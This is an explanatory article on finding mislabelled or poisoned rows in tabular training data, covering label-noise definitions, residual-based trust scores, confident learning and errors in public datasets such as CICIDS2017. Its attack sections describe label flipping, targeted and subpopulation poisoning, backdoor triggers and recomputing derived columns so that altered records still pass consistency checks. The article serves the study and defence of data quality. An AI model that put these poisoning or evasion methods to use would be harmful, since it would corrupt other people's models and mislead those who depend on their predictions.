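# Detecting mislabelled or poisoned records in tabular training data

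## Label errors, injected records and what a consistency check tests

Tabular data is data in rows and columns, such as a bank's loan book, a hospital's list of admissions or a log of network connections. A machine-learning model learns from such a table to predict one column from the others, then makes the same prediction for new rows. Some of the rows it learns from are usually wrong, because people mistype, software miscalculates, and occasionally someone who stands to gain from a bad prediction alters or adds a row. Researchers have built many methods for finding these rows before or during training. Many of them predict a value from the rest of the data and flag the entry if it is far from the prediction.

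### A loan table

Take a table of loans. Each row is a *record*. Four columns, the *features*, hold the amount, the monthly interest rate, the term and the monthly payment. The fifth holds the *label*: whether the borrower defaulted. (If the column to predict holds a number, such as the bank's loss on the loan, it is a numeric target.)

| Loan | Amount | Monthly rate | Months | Monthly payment | Default | What really happened |
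|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 1% | 12 | 888.49 | no | as recorded |
| B | 10,000 | 1% | 12 | 788.49 | no | the payment was 888.49 |
| C | 10,000 | 1% | 12 | 888.49 | yes | the borrower repaid |
| D | 20,000 | 1% | 12 | 1,776.98 | no | there was no such loan |

For a loan with equal monthly payments, the first three columns fix the fourth. An amount $P$ at a monthly rate $r$ over $n$ months implies a payment of

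$$M = \frac{Pr}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

which comes to 888.49 for 10,000 at 1% over 12 months. Loan B has 788.49, so something in that record is wrong, and one can see it without looking at any other loan. The arithmetic even narrows down the culprit. If only one entry is wrong, it can't be the rate, because twelve payments of 788.49 add up to less than the amount lent. It can't be the term either: at 1%, 13 months gives a payment of 824.15 and 14 months gives 769.01. That leaves the payment or the amount, and there the rule runs out, since 788.49 is the correct payment on a loan of 8,874.52.

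Loan C breaks no rule, because amount, rate, term and payment affect the probability of default but don't determine whether somebody defaults. The *residual* is the gap between a recorded value and the value a model predicts for it from other data. Suppose a model fitted to the other loans puts loan C's chance of default at 4%. If a default counts as 1, loan C's label has a residual of 0.96. About 400 of every 10,000 such loans really do default, and those correct records have the same residual. Numeric targets and class labels therefore need different scores, though both scores start from the residual.

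A residual also means little if the model was fitted to the record. A flexible model can memorise loan C's incorrect default label and then predict default. The usual remedy is to use an *out-of-sample prediction*, which comes from a model not fitted to that record. Cross-validation produces one for every record by splitting the table into, say, five parts, fitting the model on four, predicting the fifth, and repeating until each part has been predicted.

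The payment formula and the comparison with a prediction are both *consistency checks*, which test whether a record agrees with fixed rules or with patterns in the other data.

### When a label counts as wrong

"Mislabelled" is hard to define in general. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024), a survey of detection methods, formally defines it in two cases. In the easy case, which includes the payment column, the features determine the label. Some function $f$ then gives the correct label $f(x)$ for every record with features $x$, and a label is wrong if it differs from $f(x)$.

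In the other case the features leave the label open, and all that exists for a given $x$ is a probability for each possible label. If 99% of records with the same features belong to one class and 1% to another, is a record from the 1% mislabelled? George and colleagues settle the matter with a threshold $\tau$. A record $(x, y)$ counts as mislabelled if

$$P(Y=y \mid X=x) < \tau$$

where $P$ is the true probability, before any corruption of the labels. The easy case fits in as well, because there every probability is 0 or 1.

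The loan table shows the drawback of this definition. With $\tau$ at 5%, every recorded default among the loans with a 4% risk counts as mislabelled, including the 400 that happened. With $\tau$ at 3%, none of them does, and loan C passes as genuine. The definition depends on how probable a label is, not on whether it matches what the borrower did. George and colleagues chose it because someone filtering a training set mostly wants to keep the labels that are also the most likely ones in the test data. They warn that it suits other purposes badly, such as predicting well for under-represented groups. The warning probably matters for a bank, since its rare cases are the defaults. For most purposes, it seems better to keep "mislabelled" for a label that differs from what happened, and to treat an improbable label as a reason to check the record.

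Nobody knows the true probabilities, so detectors use a *trust score*, a number that ranks records from most to least likely to be wrong. The scores only need to put records in the same order as the true probabilities would.

Even the order is hard to determine where data is sparse. If the table has thousands of loans like loan C and nearly all the borrowers repaid, a recorded default stands out. If they split evenly between default and repayment, neither label is suspicious. With only three similar loans, two repaid and one in default, the default may be an error, a sign that such borrowers are risky, or chance, and it's impossible to tell which from the data alone. Rare but correct records are found in these sparse parts of the table, and they can be the most informative ones in it.

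How label errors are distributed matters as well as how many there are. Under *random label noise*, errors occur independently of a record's features and true class, as when a clerk hits the wrong key in 2% of records regardless of the loan. Sometimes the error rate depends on the true class alone, as when a bank records defaults as "no default" more often than the reverse. Under *feature-dependent label noise*, errors are more frequent for some kinds of record than for others. Suppose the bank fills in the default column after twelve months and never updates it. Three-year loans that fail in the second year then stay in the table as "no default", and a model trained on the table learns that long loans are safe. Its predictions agree with the wrong labels, so those labels have small residuals.

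### Accidents and attacks

Loan B is an example of a changed feature, loan C of a changed label, and loan D of an *injected record*, a row that an attacker adds to the table. The first two can happen by accident or on purpose. Accidents can also add spurious rows, for instance when a faulty import writes one loan twice. The survey by George and colleagues covers accidents and imperfect labelling rules and expressly excludes attacks.

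The standard vocabulary for attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines *data poisoning* as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying training samples. If the adversary can change only the labels, the attack is called label flipping.

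The attacker's goal determines how many records the attack needs and how visible it is. A saboteur may want the bank's model to be bad at everything, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning. With simple label flipping, this may require corrupting a large share of the table (a high *contamination rate*), and the damage usually shows in the ordinary performance figures. An applicant with a poor credit history wants to change only the prediction about themselves. This is targeted poisoning, and it may need only a handful of records, as when Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, planted wrongly labelled copies of one row among the labelled rows from which a pretrained model made its prediction. Accuracy on all other rows can stay the same, in which case average performance figures won't reveal the attack.

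Vassilev and colleagues describe subpopulation attacks, in which the attacker picks out a group by a few shared features and, in tabular data, flips labels within it. A crooked broker might use one to get loans approved for every client from one town with one kind of job. The number of poisoned records grows with the size of the group. Vassilev and colleagues also describe backdoor poisoning, in which attackers plant a pattern in some training records and later add the same pattern to any record whose prediction they want to change. In a loan table, the pattern could be a requested amount ending in 37, so any applicant could join the affected group by asking for such an amount.

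### Wrong records in two public tables

CICIDS2017 is a table of network connections that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded over five days in a test network, with simulated attacks among ordinary traffic. It has more than 2.8 million records, called flows, and researchers use it widely to train and compare intrusion detectors. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen went back to the raw traffic and reconstructed or relabelled more than 20% of the records.

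One fault was in the software that split the traffic into flows. It closed a flow at the first packet signalling that one side had finished sending, although a connection ends only when both sides have finished. The leftover packets then became a separate record with the same label as the original connection. These spurious records made up 25.9% of the table, and no attacker had inserted them.

The creators had also labelled every flow between an attacking and a victim machine during the hours of the attack as an attack, without checking that it was hostile. Many of these flows were failed connections that carried no data from the attacker. Engelen and colleagues first repaired the flows and then removed the attack label from these empty ones. Botnet records fell from 2,208 to 738, brute-force attacks on web logins from 1,365 to 151, and cross-site scripting attacks from 679 to 27. Across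 all attack classes, the difference was 9,103 records.

The failed connections labelled as attacks did come from attack tools. But Engelen and colleagues argue that the label is inappropriate for a detector that judges each flow by itself, because such a detector can't tell a failed connection in an attack from any other failed connection. This is the ambiguity described in the previous section, and it occurred in a table that looked authoritative because it had hundreds of thousands of attack records.

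A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, found 45% of the botnet flows in the original table and 99% in the corrected one. Its overall accuracy was 0.99 on both, which made the difference easy to miss. Some of the gain presumably comes from the test records, which the correction also cleaned. The label errors were feature-dependent, meaning that the mislabelled records resembled one another, so the forest trained on the original table learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet traffic.

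Lanvin and colleagues, in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, reported attacks that lacked a correct label, along with duplicated and misordered packets. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) still had to remove 384,746 exact duplicates and 28 flows whose features occurred under two different labels when preparing a later corrected release for new experiments. Duplicates are not necessarily false, but they matter for out-of-sample predictions because a model trained on a copy of a record has in effect already seen that record.

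The German credit data has a different kind of fault. It contains 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975, 700 good and 300 bad, with the features stored as numeric codes. The notes to a corrected version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), state that the widely used older version "suffers from severe errors in the coding information". The notes give no count of wrong rows, and a count would mean little because a wrong entry in the code list affects every row that uses the code. Residuals can't reveal this kind of error, because swapping the meanings of codes 1 and 2 for a whole column leaves every statistical relation between the codes and the other columns unchanged.

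### Precision, recall and AUROC

Comparisons of detectors often report three figures. The first is *precision*, the share of flagged records that are wrong. It equals TP/(TP + FP), where TP is the number of wrong records flagged and FP is the number of good records flagged. If a check flags 200 loans and 80 of them are wrong, its precision is 40%.

*Recall* is the share of wrong records that the check flags, TP/(TP + FN), where FN is the number of wrong records it misses. If the table has 100 wrong loans and the check flags 80 of them, its recall is 80%.

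*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of a whole ranking without fixing a cut-off. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, the share of good records that the check flags, as the cut-off changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly drawn wrong record ranks as more suspicious than a randomly drawn good one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

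A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at any cut-off people would use. In one of Zaro's tests, an intrusion detector that had never trained on port scans ranked them with an AUROC of 0.949, yet caught only 10% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. That test involved network attacks rather than errors in a table, but the same arithmetic applies. If 100 records in a table of 10,000 loans were wrong, a detector with the same performance would catch 10 of them and also flag 99 correct records, a precision of about 9%.

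### Agreement and truth

Calculating a consistency check's recall and precision requires knowing which records are wrong. The check itself runs without that information and measures how closely a record agrees with a formula or with other records.

A consistency check can flag correct records and pass false ones. If a bank takes 100 off the monthly payment for its own staff, their correct records will look just like loan B, and the mistake is in assuming that the formula holds for every loan. False records that pass are more troublesome, because an attacker can create them deliberately. Zaro used eight arithmetic identities that hold in every clean test record of the network data, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. Small alterations meant to slip attacks past a detector broke these identities in 74% to 93% of the altered records, averaged over the eight identities.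 Recomputing the dependent columns after each alteration restored all eight, and the altered records evaded the detectors about as often as before. The experiment altered the inputs of already trained detectors, so it did not directly test poisoned training data, but it suggests that an attacker can satisfy a known rule with little effort or loss of effectiveness.

Loan D is a small example of the same trick. Its payment is correct to the cent for 20,000 at 1% over 12 months, and "no default" is the most probable label for a loan of that kind, so the record looks ordinary when compared with the formula and the other loans. But it has no borrower. To discover that, someone would have to look for the contract or the money transfer, and neither is in the table.

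## Residual scores for numeric targets

Suppose the last column of the loan table held the bank's loss on each loan, in thousands, instead of a yes or no. For one loan, the model predicts a loss of 2, but the table has 12. Whether a residual of 10 is alarming depends on how good the prediction was and how much such losses normally vary. Zhou, Mueller and colleagues introduced a trust score that accounts for both in *Detecting Errors in a Numerical Response via any Regression Model* (2023), and published a revised version in the journal *Data-centric Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Two of them worked at Cleanlab, which sells data-cleaning software and maintains an open-source library with a version of the method.

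The method works with any regression model, meaning any model that predicts a number. However, most regression models give a single number without estimating how far off it might be, so one has to fit more models to get that estimate. A classifier usually avoids this extra step because it gives a probability for every class, including the recorded label.

### Three reasons for a large residual

The starting point is the absolute residual

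$$r(x,y) = |y-\hat f(x)|$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the out-of-sample prediction from cross-validation. If the model is a sensible one, $r$ can be large for three reasons.

- The recorded value is wrong.
- The table has too few similar records, so the prediction is poor. A bank with thousands of car loans and six loans for fishing boats will predict losses on the boats badly. The usual name for this is epistemic uncertainty, and more boat loans would reduce it.
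- Losses on such loans naturally vary a lot. This is aleatoric uncertainty. More records of the same kind don't reduce it, though an additional column might, such as the value of the collateral.

Only the first reason is an error in the data. To allow for the other two, Zhou and colleagues estimate each of them for every record. For the shortage of similar records, they draw many bootstrap samples (random samples of the table's rows, with repeats), fit a model to each, and take the standard deviation of the resulting predictions. Call this $u$. Where data is plentiful the models agree and $u$ is small. For the natural spread, they train a second model to predict the size of the residual from the features. Call its prediction $s$. They then propose two scores:

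$$S_a = \frac{r}{u+s} \qquad\qquad S_g = \frac{r}{\sqrt{u\,s}}$$

Suppose two loans each have a residual of 10. The first is an ordinary car loan with $u=1$ and $s=2$, so $S_a = 10/3 = 3.33$. The second is a boat loan with $u=4$ and $s=8$, so $S_a = 10/12 = 0.83$. The loans tie on the plain residual, but $S_a$ ranks the car loan well above the boat loan for checking. $S_g$ gives the same order, with scores of 7.07 and 1.77.

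The two scores can disagree when one uncertainty is close to zero. With $u=0.1$ and $s=9$, a residual of 10 is about what one should expect, and $S_a$ is only 1.10. But $\sqrt{us}$ is 0.95, so $S_g$ is 10.5, well above the car loan's score. On this ground alone, $S_a$ looks safer.

Even in $S_a$, the equal weights are a convenience. The two terms overlap, because $s$ is the expected size of the whole prediction error, which already includes some of the error from having too few records. In *CLEAR*, Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025) calibrate a separate weight for each kind of uncertainty when they build prediction intervals. The same could presumably be done here, although the goal here is to rank errors well, not to build intervals that contain the right share of values.

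### What the theorems guarantee

Zhou and colleagues model a correct value as $y=f(x)+\varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true relationship and $\varepsilon$ is ordinary noise. A wrong value has an extra term, $y=f(x)+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^*$. Their first theorem compares a correct record with a wrong one. It assumes that the ordinary noise averages zero and peaks there, that the corruption $\varepsilon^*$ is independent of that noise, and that the wrong record's total deviation tends to be larger than the correct one's in a fairly weak sense (third-order stochastic dominance). Under these conditions, the wrong record has the larger residual with probability at least one half.

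One half is what a coin toss would achieve, so the general guarantee is modest. For normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a corruption of fixed size $a$, Zhou and colleagues prove that the probability exceeds one half for any $a$ other than zero and approaches 1 exponentially as $a$ grows. In this case it even has a simple closed form,

$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{a}{\sqrt2}\right)^2+\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{a}{\sqrt2}\right)\right)^2$$

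where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It comes to 64% for $a=1$, 86% for $a=2$ and 97% for $a=3$. These are also the AUROC values for such errors. So an error about as large as the ordinary noise is hard to find even for someone who knows $f$ exactly.

In practice nobody knows $f$. The result also holds for a fitted model if its predictions converge to $f$ everywhere. Wrong records in the training data can prevent this convergence by shifting the fitted model, sometimes so far that those records no longer look unusual.

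Another theorem compares the rescaled scores with the plain residual. If the correct record has the larger $u+s$, then $S_a$ is at least as likely as $r$ to rank the wrong record first, because dividing by a larger number lowers the correct record's score relative to the wrong one's. By the same argument, if the *wrong* record has the larger $u+s$, rescaling either lowers its chance of ranking first or leaves it unchanged. A wrong figure on a boat loan therefore tends to move down the list. Rescaling helps when the plain residual would have filled the top of the list with correct but unpredictable records, and whether that happens in a given table is an empirical question.

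Two of the assumptions are easy to violate. Zhou and colleagues assume that the features are clean. If a clerk mistyped the loan amount, the predicted loss is wrong, and the large residual makes the recorded loss look wrong when it may be correct. They also assume that the corruption is independent of the ordinary noise. If a clerk finds unusually large losses implausible and replaces each with the typical figure, the corruption cancels the noise, and the falsified records have some of the smallest residuals in the table.

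### Removing records and refitting

Wrong values distort the predictions and also both uncertainty estimates. Zhou and colleagues therefore remove the most suspicious records and start again:

1. Score every record using cross-validation.
2. Remove the $k$% of records with the worst scores and refit the model to the rest, again with cross-validation.
3. Predict every record in the full table, including the removed ones, and compute $R^2$.
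4. Repeat for each $k$ up to a maximum that the user considers possible, generally no more than 20, and keep the $k$ with the highest $R^2$.

$R^2$ measures how much better the model's predictions are than simply predicting the average:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat f(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average of the recorded values, and both sums run over the full table. If they ran over only the remaining records, the search would always choose the largest $k$ available, because deleting the least predictable records raises $R^2$ even when they contain no errors. For example, in an error-free table with normally distributed noise and an $R^2$ of 0.80, deleting the 10% of records with the largest residuals raises $R^2$ on the remaining 90% to about 0.87, and deleting more raises it further.

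When $R^2$ is computed on the full table, deleting records raises it only if the refitted model predicts better. In *Detecting Errors in Numerical Data via any Regression Model*, a plain-language account of the method, Mueller, Kumar and colleagues (2023) explain the stopping point: removing wrong records can improve predictions, while removing correct ones makes them worse by leaving less data to learn from.

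This reasoning is sound when errors fall in both directions, but less reliable when they lean one way, because the full table still contains them. Suppose 10% of the recorded losses are 3 too high. With plenty of data, a model fitted by least squares will predict values that are 0.3 too high everywhere. These predictions add 0.81 to the mean squared error on the full table, whereas correct predictions would add 0.90. The biased model therefore gets the higher $R^2$, which favours removing nothing. This matters less in small tables, where wrong values do damage mainly by making the fit erratic.

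The whole procedure takes roughly $F(2+B)T$, where $T$ is the time for one fit, $B$ is the number of bootstrap samples, and $F$ is the number of filtering rounds. Zhou and colleagues usually needed four or five rounds. With five rounds and five bootstrap samples, the procedure takes about 35 times as long as fitting the model once.

Cleanlab's library simplifies the published method. To choose $k$, its source code ranks records by plain residual and tries removing 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20% of them, then tries a few values around the best. If no removal beats the original $R^2$, it sets $k$ to zero. A more consequential change is that it uses a single $s$ for the whole table, so a record from a naturally unpredictable group gets no allowance for that unless its $u$ is also large. Results for the published score may therefore not hold for the library.

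Cleanlab's *Find Noisy Labels in Regression Datasets* demonstrates the library on the grades of more than 900 students, where the task is to predict a final score from three exam scores and some notes. The library flagged 141 final scores, and deleting them raised $R^2$ on separate test data from 0.838 to 0.926. The worst record was plainly wrong. It gave a final score of 17.4 to a student with exam scores of 67, 93 and 93, for whom the model predicted 84.1. But the library also flagged a correct final score of 73.5, for a student with exam scores of 97, 0 and 94, because the model predicted 63.2. A zero between two excellent results is presumably rare, and $u$ is supposed to prevent this kind of false alarm.

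### Simulated errors of known size

Zhou and colleagues simulated two kinds of table to see when rescaling helps. Each table had 200 records and five features, and they shifted the target by a fixed amount in 10% of the records. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

In the first kind of table, the uncertainty is uneven. About 10% of the values of each feature fall in a sparse region. Elsewhere the target splits into two branches up to 4 apart. A model that predicts the average ends up between the branches, so at the widest point nearly every correct record has a residual of about 2. In an illustration with errors of that size, the plain residual identified 6 of 27 errors and $S_a$ identified 19. This demonstrates the idea well, but the data were designed to show it. The second kind of table has a linear relationship with the same noise everywhere, so the plain residual should do well.

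The main measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A random ranking scores about 0.10 here, the share of records that are wrong, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table below shows the results for upward shifts before any filtering. Downward shifts gave similar figures.

| Simulated table and model | Score | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 |
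|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven uncertainty, random forest, apparently fitted to clean values | $r$ | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| | $S_a$ | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Uneven uncertainty, LightGBM, fitted to contaminated values | $r$ | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| | $S_a$ | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Even noise, LightGBM, fitted to contaminated values | $r$ | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| | $S_a$ | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

(LightGBM is a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before.)

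Rescaling doubles the AUPRC for small errors when the training values are clean. Most of that advantage disappears when they are contaminated, but the two experiments also use different models, so contamination may not be the only cause. When the noise is even across records, $S_a$ does slightly worse than the plain residual, because there are no differences in noise to correct for and dividing by two imperfect estimates only adds random error to the ranking.

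Filtering helped most with large errors. For a shift of 3, the AUPRC of $S_a$ rose from 0.62 to 0.70 under uneven uncertainty and from 0.79 to 0.92 under even noise. For a shift of 1, it fell from 0.21 to 0.20 under uneven uncertainty and rose from 0.24 to 0.27 under even noise.

When the errors were small, the loop removed mostly correct records, although, as Zhou and colleagues point out, it removed about as many records as there were errors. Under uneven uncertainty with a shift of −1, filtering by $S_a$ deleted 12% of the table on average, and the contamination rate among the remaining records fell only from 10% to 8.8%. In a table of 200, that means about 24 deleted records, of which four or five were erroneous. With a shift of −3, about half of the deleted records were erroneous.

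### Five datasets with known true values

Simulated errors may not resemble real ones, so Zhou and colleagues assembled five datasets with two versions of the target, a lower-quality one to search for errors and a better one to check the results.

- **Air quality.** The target is a carbon monoxide reading. The cheap version comes from a sensor that drifts, the better one from a certified analyser at the same place.
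- **Metaphor novelty.** Five online workers rated how novel a metaphor was, and experts rated it too. The average of the five is the cheap version.
- **Politeness of requests on Stack Exchange.** The cheap version is the rating of one randomly chosen annotator, the better one the median of five.
- **Politeness of requests on Wikipedia.** The design is the same.
- **Telomere measurements.** These are simulated, with errors meant to resemble those of a real laboratory method.

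In three of the five datasets, the features are numerical representations of words or sentences, so only the air-quality data is an ordinary table. The definition of an error also makes detection easier. Zhou and colleagues looked at the distribution of the gaps between the two versions and counted a value as wrong only if its gap was unusually large. Smaller errors count as correct, so a detector that ranks them highly loses precision.

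In the first experiment, they fitted four kinds of model to the more accurate values and then scored the less accurate ones. Using $S_a$ instead of the plain residual raised AUPRC by 13% to 139% on the air-quality data, depending on the model, by 63% to 93% on the metaphor data, and by 2% to 14% on the two politeness datasets. On the telomere data the gain was close to zero, and $S_g$ did up to 15% worse than the plain residual. AUROC hardly changed on any dataset, so the improvement is mostly at the top of the ranking, which is the part a human reviewer would read. These figures are closer to a best case than to what to expect in practice, because someone with a dirty table usually has no true values to fit a model to.

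The second experiment is more realistic, because there the model learned from the contaminated values. Zhou and colleagues compared their filtering loop with RANSAC (random sample consensus), which Fischler and Bolles introduced in 1981. RANSAC fits a model to a small random subset of records, counts how many other records lie close to the fit, repeats this many times and keeps the fit with the most support. It then discards the records far from that fit. Both procedures used LightGBM. The reported shares of errors before and after filtering make it possible to work out how many of the discarded records were in fact wrong:

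| Dataset | Wrong at the start | Removed by the $S_a$ loop | Of these, wrong | Removed by RANSAC | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 5.1% | 7.0% | 8% | 2.1% | 16% |
| Metaphor novelty | 6.6% | 18.0% | 9% | 43.6% | 9% |
| Politeness, Stack Exchange | 11.9% | 5.0% | 82% | 72.4% | 16% |
| Politeness, Wikipedia | 23.0% | 24.0% | 56% | n/a | n/a |
| Telomere | 4.7% | 18.0% | 26% | 0.6% | 82% |

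(The RANSAC software accepts only numeric features, which ruled out the Wikipedia data.)

The loop worked well on the politeness ratings. On the telomere data it removed nearly every error, but also removed about three correct records for each wrong one. On the air-quality and metaphor data it did little better than deleting records at random.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that their loop generally beats RANSAC, which tends to remove far too much data or far too little. RANSAC discarded 72% of the Stack Exchange data when only 12% was erroneous. But it ran with default settings, and some tuning might have helped. The two methods also led to nearly equal rankings. With $S_a$, AUPRC was 0.07 after the loop and 0.08 after RANSAC for air quality, 0.09 and 0.10 for metaphors, 0.68 and 0.65 for Stack Exchange, and 0.83 and 0.80 for telomeres. A random ranking would get about 0.05 on the air-quality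 data.

Zhou and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94 and an AUPRC of 0.09 for the metaphor data after their filtering, but one of these figures must be a mistake. With 6.6% of the records wrong, a ranking with an AUROC of 0.94 can't have an AUPRC below about 0.3. RANSAC's AUROC of 0.64 on the same data fits its AUPRC much better, so the 0.30 lead over RANSAC in AUROC is probably not real.

They also tested simpler alternatives to the residual and averaged the results over all datasets and models. A score that ignores the features and measures only how unusual the target value is had an AUPRC of 0.19, against 0.42 for the residual. Dividing the residual by the size of the recorded value gave 0.36. Sorting the target into ten bins and applying a method for class labels gave 0.31. The only score to match the residual, also at 0.42, came from finding isolated points in a plot of residuals against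 recorded values.

### Biased errors and small errors

Zhou and colleagues warn that corruptions "may be systematically biased, which no statistical procedure can detect". In that case, their scores have no advantage over the plain residual. If a sensor reads too high for a month, the model learns the high readings as normal, just as it would learn from a default column that the bank never updates. The air-quality sensor was prone to drift, which may be why the results on that dataset were so poor. The claim that no statistical procedure can detect such bias holds if the only data available are the biased column and features that can't expose the bias, but a handful of readings from the certified analyser would make it detectable.

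Errors of modest size are the other difficulty, and later work on a related family of filters is consistent with this. *On the Regressand Noise Problem* (Martín, Sáez and Corchado, 2021) adapted fourteen filters from class labels to numeric targets. *Effect of instance selection algorithms on prediction error of numerical variables* (Solís and Muñoz-Alvarado, 2025) tested six filters on 52 datasets. One of them, RegENN, predicts a record from its nine nearest neighbours and removes it if the residual exceeds a multiple of the standard deviation of the neighbours' targets. The paper's own variant replaces that standard deviation with the neighbours' average prediction error, which is similar to dividing by $s$.

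Solís and Muñoz-Alvarado changed 10%, 30% or 50% of the training targets by between 10% and 200% of their value, applied each filter, and measured how well a random forest then predicted untouched test records. RegENN and its variants helped more as the errors grew, whatever the share of wrong records. In most datasets, there was no evidence that filtering improved predictions when no errors were added, or when the changes were only 10% of the value and affected 10% or 30% of the records. Missing a small error may do little harm to a model's predictions, but it matters more if the individual record has to be right, as it would for the borrower.

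Recent deep learning methods try to train well despite wrong targets instead of listing them. *Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) selects training records on the principle that records with similar features should have similar targets. GRAIN, the method Guo, Wang and Yi present in *Dual-Granularity Learning for Regression with Continuous Noisy Labels* (2026), estimates and corrects the error in each target if the error is below a threshold that adapts during training. Above the threshold, it largely disregards the exact value and uses only the rough order of the targets, on the assumption that a badly wrong target reveals little about the correct value.

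Guo and colleagues tested GRAIN on image tasks, such as predicting age from photographs of faces. On X-rays with real errors in the recorded bone age, its mean absolute error was 12.85, against 13.12 for the best competing method, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. They measured prediction accuracy but did not check whether GRAIN had identified the records with errors. Neither their comparison nor that of Solís and Muñoz-Alvarado included the scores of Zhou and colleagues.

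## Scores for class labels

A wrong class label isn't too high or too low. It is a different category, so the residual has to come from the probabilities that a classifier gives. Write $\hat p_k(x)$ for the out-of-sample probability of class $k$ for a record with features $x$. If the recorded label is $y$, the residual is

$$1-\hat p_y(x)$$

For loan C, this was 0.96. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) calls $\hat p_y(x)$ the record's *self-confidence*. The lower it is, the more suspicious the label. Many detectors instead use the loss $-\log\hat p_y(x)$, which is higher for more suspicious labels and so gives the same ranking.

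The *margin* compares the recorded label with its strongest rival:

$$\hat p_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}\hat p_k(x)$$

With two classes, the margin is $2\hat p_y(x)-1$ and ranks the records exactly as self-confidence does. With more classes, the rankings can differ. Suppose the bank records loans as "repaid", "late" or "default", and two loans labelled "late" both have a self-confidence of 0.30. For the first loan, the other two classes have a predicted probability of 0.35 each, so its margin is −0.05. For the second loan, "repaid" has 0.68 and "default" 0.02, so its margin is −0.38. The margin puts the second loan higher on the list, which seems right, because it has a clear candidate for the correct label while the first is just hard to predict.

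Probabilities already partly account for natural variation. If 30% of similar loans default, a genuine default has a residual of 0.70 instead of 0.96. But a probability of 30% can be based on ten similar loans or ten thousand, and the score is the same. George and colleagues mention a variant that adjusts self-confidence for the prediction's entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a 30% prediction has the same entropy in both cases.

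### Four choices behind a trust score

Most detectors of wrong labels differ less than their names suggest. George and colleagues break them down into four parts:

1. A base model, which learns from the table.
2. A quantity to measure on that model for each record, such as the margin.
3. An ensemble, meaning several versions of the model on which to repeat the measurement. Some methods do without one.
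4. An aggregation rule that turns the measurements into one trust score.

The plain residual for numeric targets fits this scheme too. Its base model is any regression model, the quantity is the absolute residual, the ensemble comes from cross-validation, and the aggregation rule keeps only the value from the model that had not seen the record. The methods in the rest of this section make these choices:

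| Method | Base model | Quantity measured | Ensemble | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | any classifier with probabilities | probability of each class | cross-validation | out-of-sample value, then a threshold for each class |
| Neighbour disagreement | nearest neighbours | whether the prediction matches the label | leaving out one record at a time | out-of-sample value |
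| Area under the margin | neural network or boosted trees | margin | successive stages of training | average |
| Self-influence | usually a linear model or neural network | effect of a record on its own prediction | none | none |
| Gradient agreement | model trained by gradient descent | similarity between gradients | successive stages of training | new decision at each step |

The evidence a method can use depends on its ensemble. Cross-validation provides out-of-sample predictions. If the ensemble consists of successive stages of training, every stage includes the record, and the evidence is how long the model takes to fit it. A method can also aggregate the measurements by taking their variance, or by counting how often the prediction for a record switches from wrong to correct during training, on the theory that mislabelled records switch more often.

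All these methods assume that the base model handles wrong labels differently from correct ones. In a decision tree, for example, a mislabelled record is often the only exception in a group of otherwise identical labels. George and colleagues warn that the assumption fails if there are too many errors for the model to find any regularity, or if the model can't capture the structure of the errors.

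### Confident learning

Ranking all records by self-confidence works badly when one class is rare. A model trained on a table with few defaults may give even typical defaults a modest probability, which puts these correct records at the top of the list. Confident learning therefore compares each probability with what is normal for its class. The method works with any type of classifier and needs only the recorded labels and the out-of-sample probabilities, which Northcutt and colleagues obtain by four-fold cross-validation.

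The threshold for class $j$ is the average self-confidence of the records with that label,

$$t_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\,:\,y=j}\hat p_j(x)$$

where $n_j$ is the number of such records. A record counts as truly belonging to class $j$ if $\hat p_j(x)\ge t_j$. If it passes several thresholds, it goes to the most probable of those classes.

Suppose the average is 0.70 for loans labelled "default" and 0.90 for loans labelled "repaid". A loan labelled "default" with a 0.93 probability of "repaid" counts as a suspected error because 0.93 exceeds 0.90. Another loan labelled "default" has a 0.80 probability of "repaid" and a 0.20 probability of "default". Both probabilities are below the averages for their classes, so the loan counts in neither class. A simpler rule that replaced every label with the most probable class would have flagged both loans as errors.

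The next step is to count the loans by recorded label and apparent true class. Northcutt and colleagues call the resulting grid the confident joint. For a table of 10,000 loans, it might look like this:

| Recorded label | Loans | Counted as "default" | Counted as "repaid" | Counted in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "default" | 1,000 | 600 | 150 | 250 |
| "repaid" | 9,000 | 72 | 7,128 | 1,800 |

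To estimate how many labels are wrong in the whole table, confident learning scales each row up to its full number of loans. With $C_{ij}$ for the number of loans labelled $i$ and counted as $j$, the estimate is

$$\hat N_{ij}=n_i\,\frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}$$

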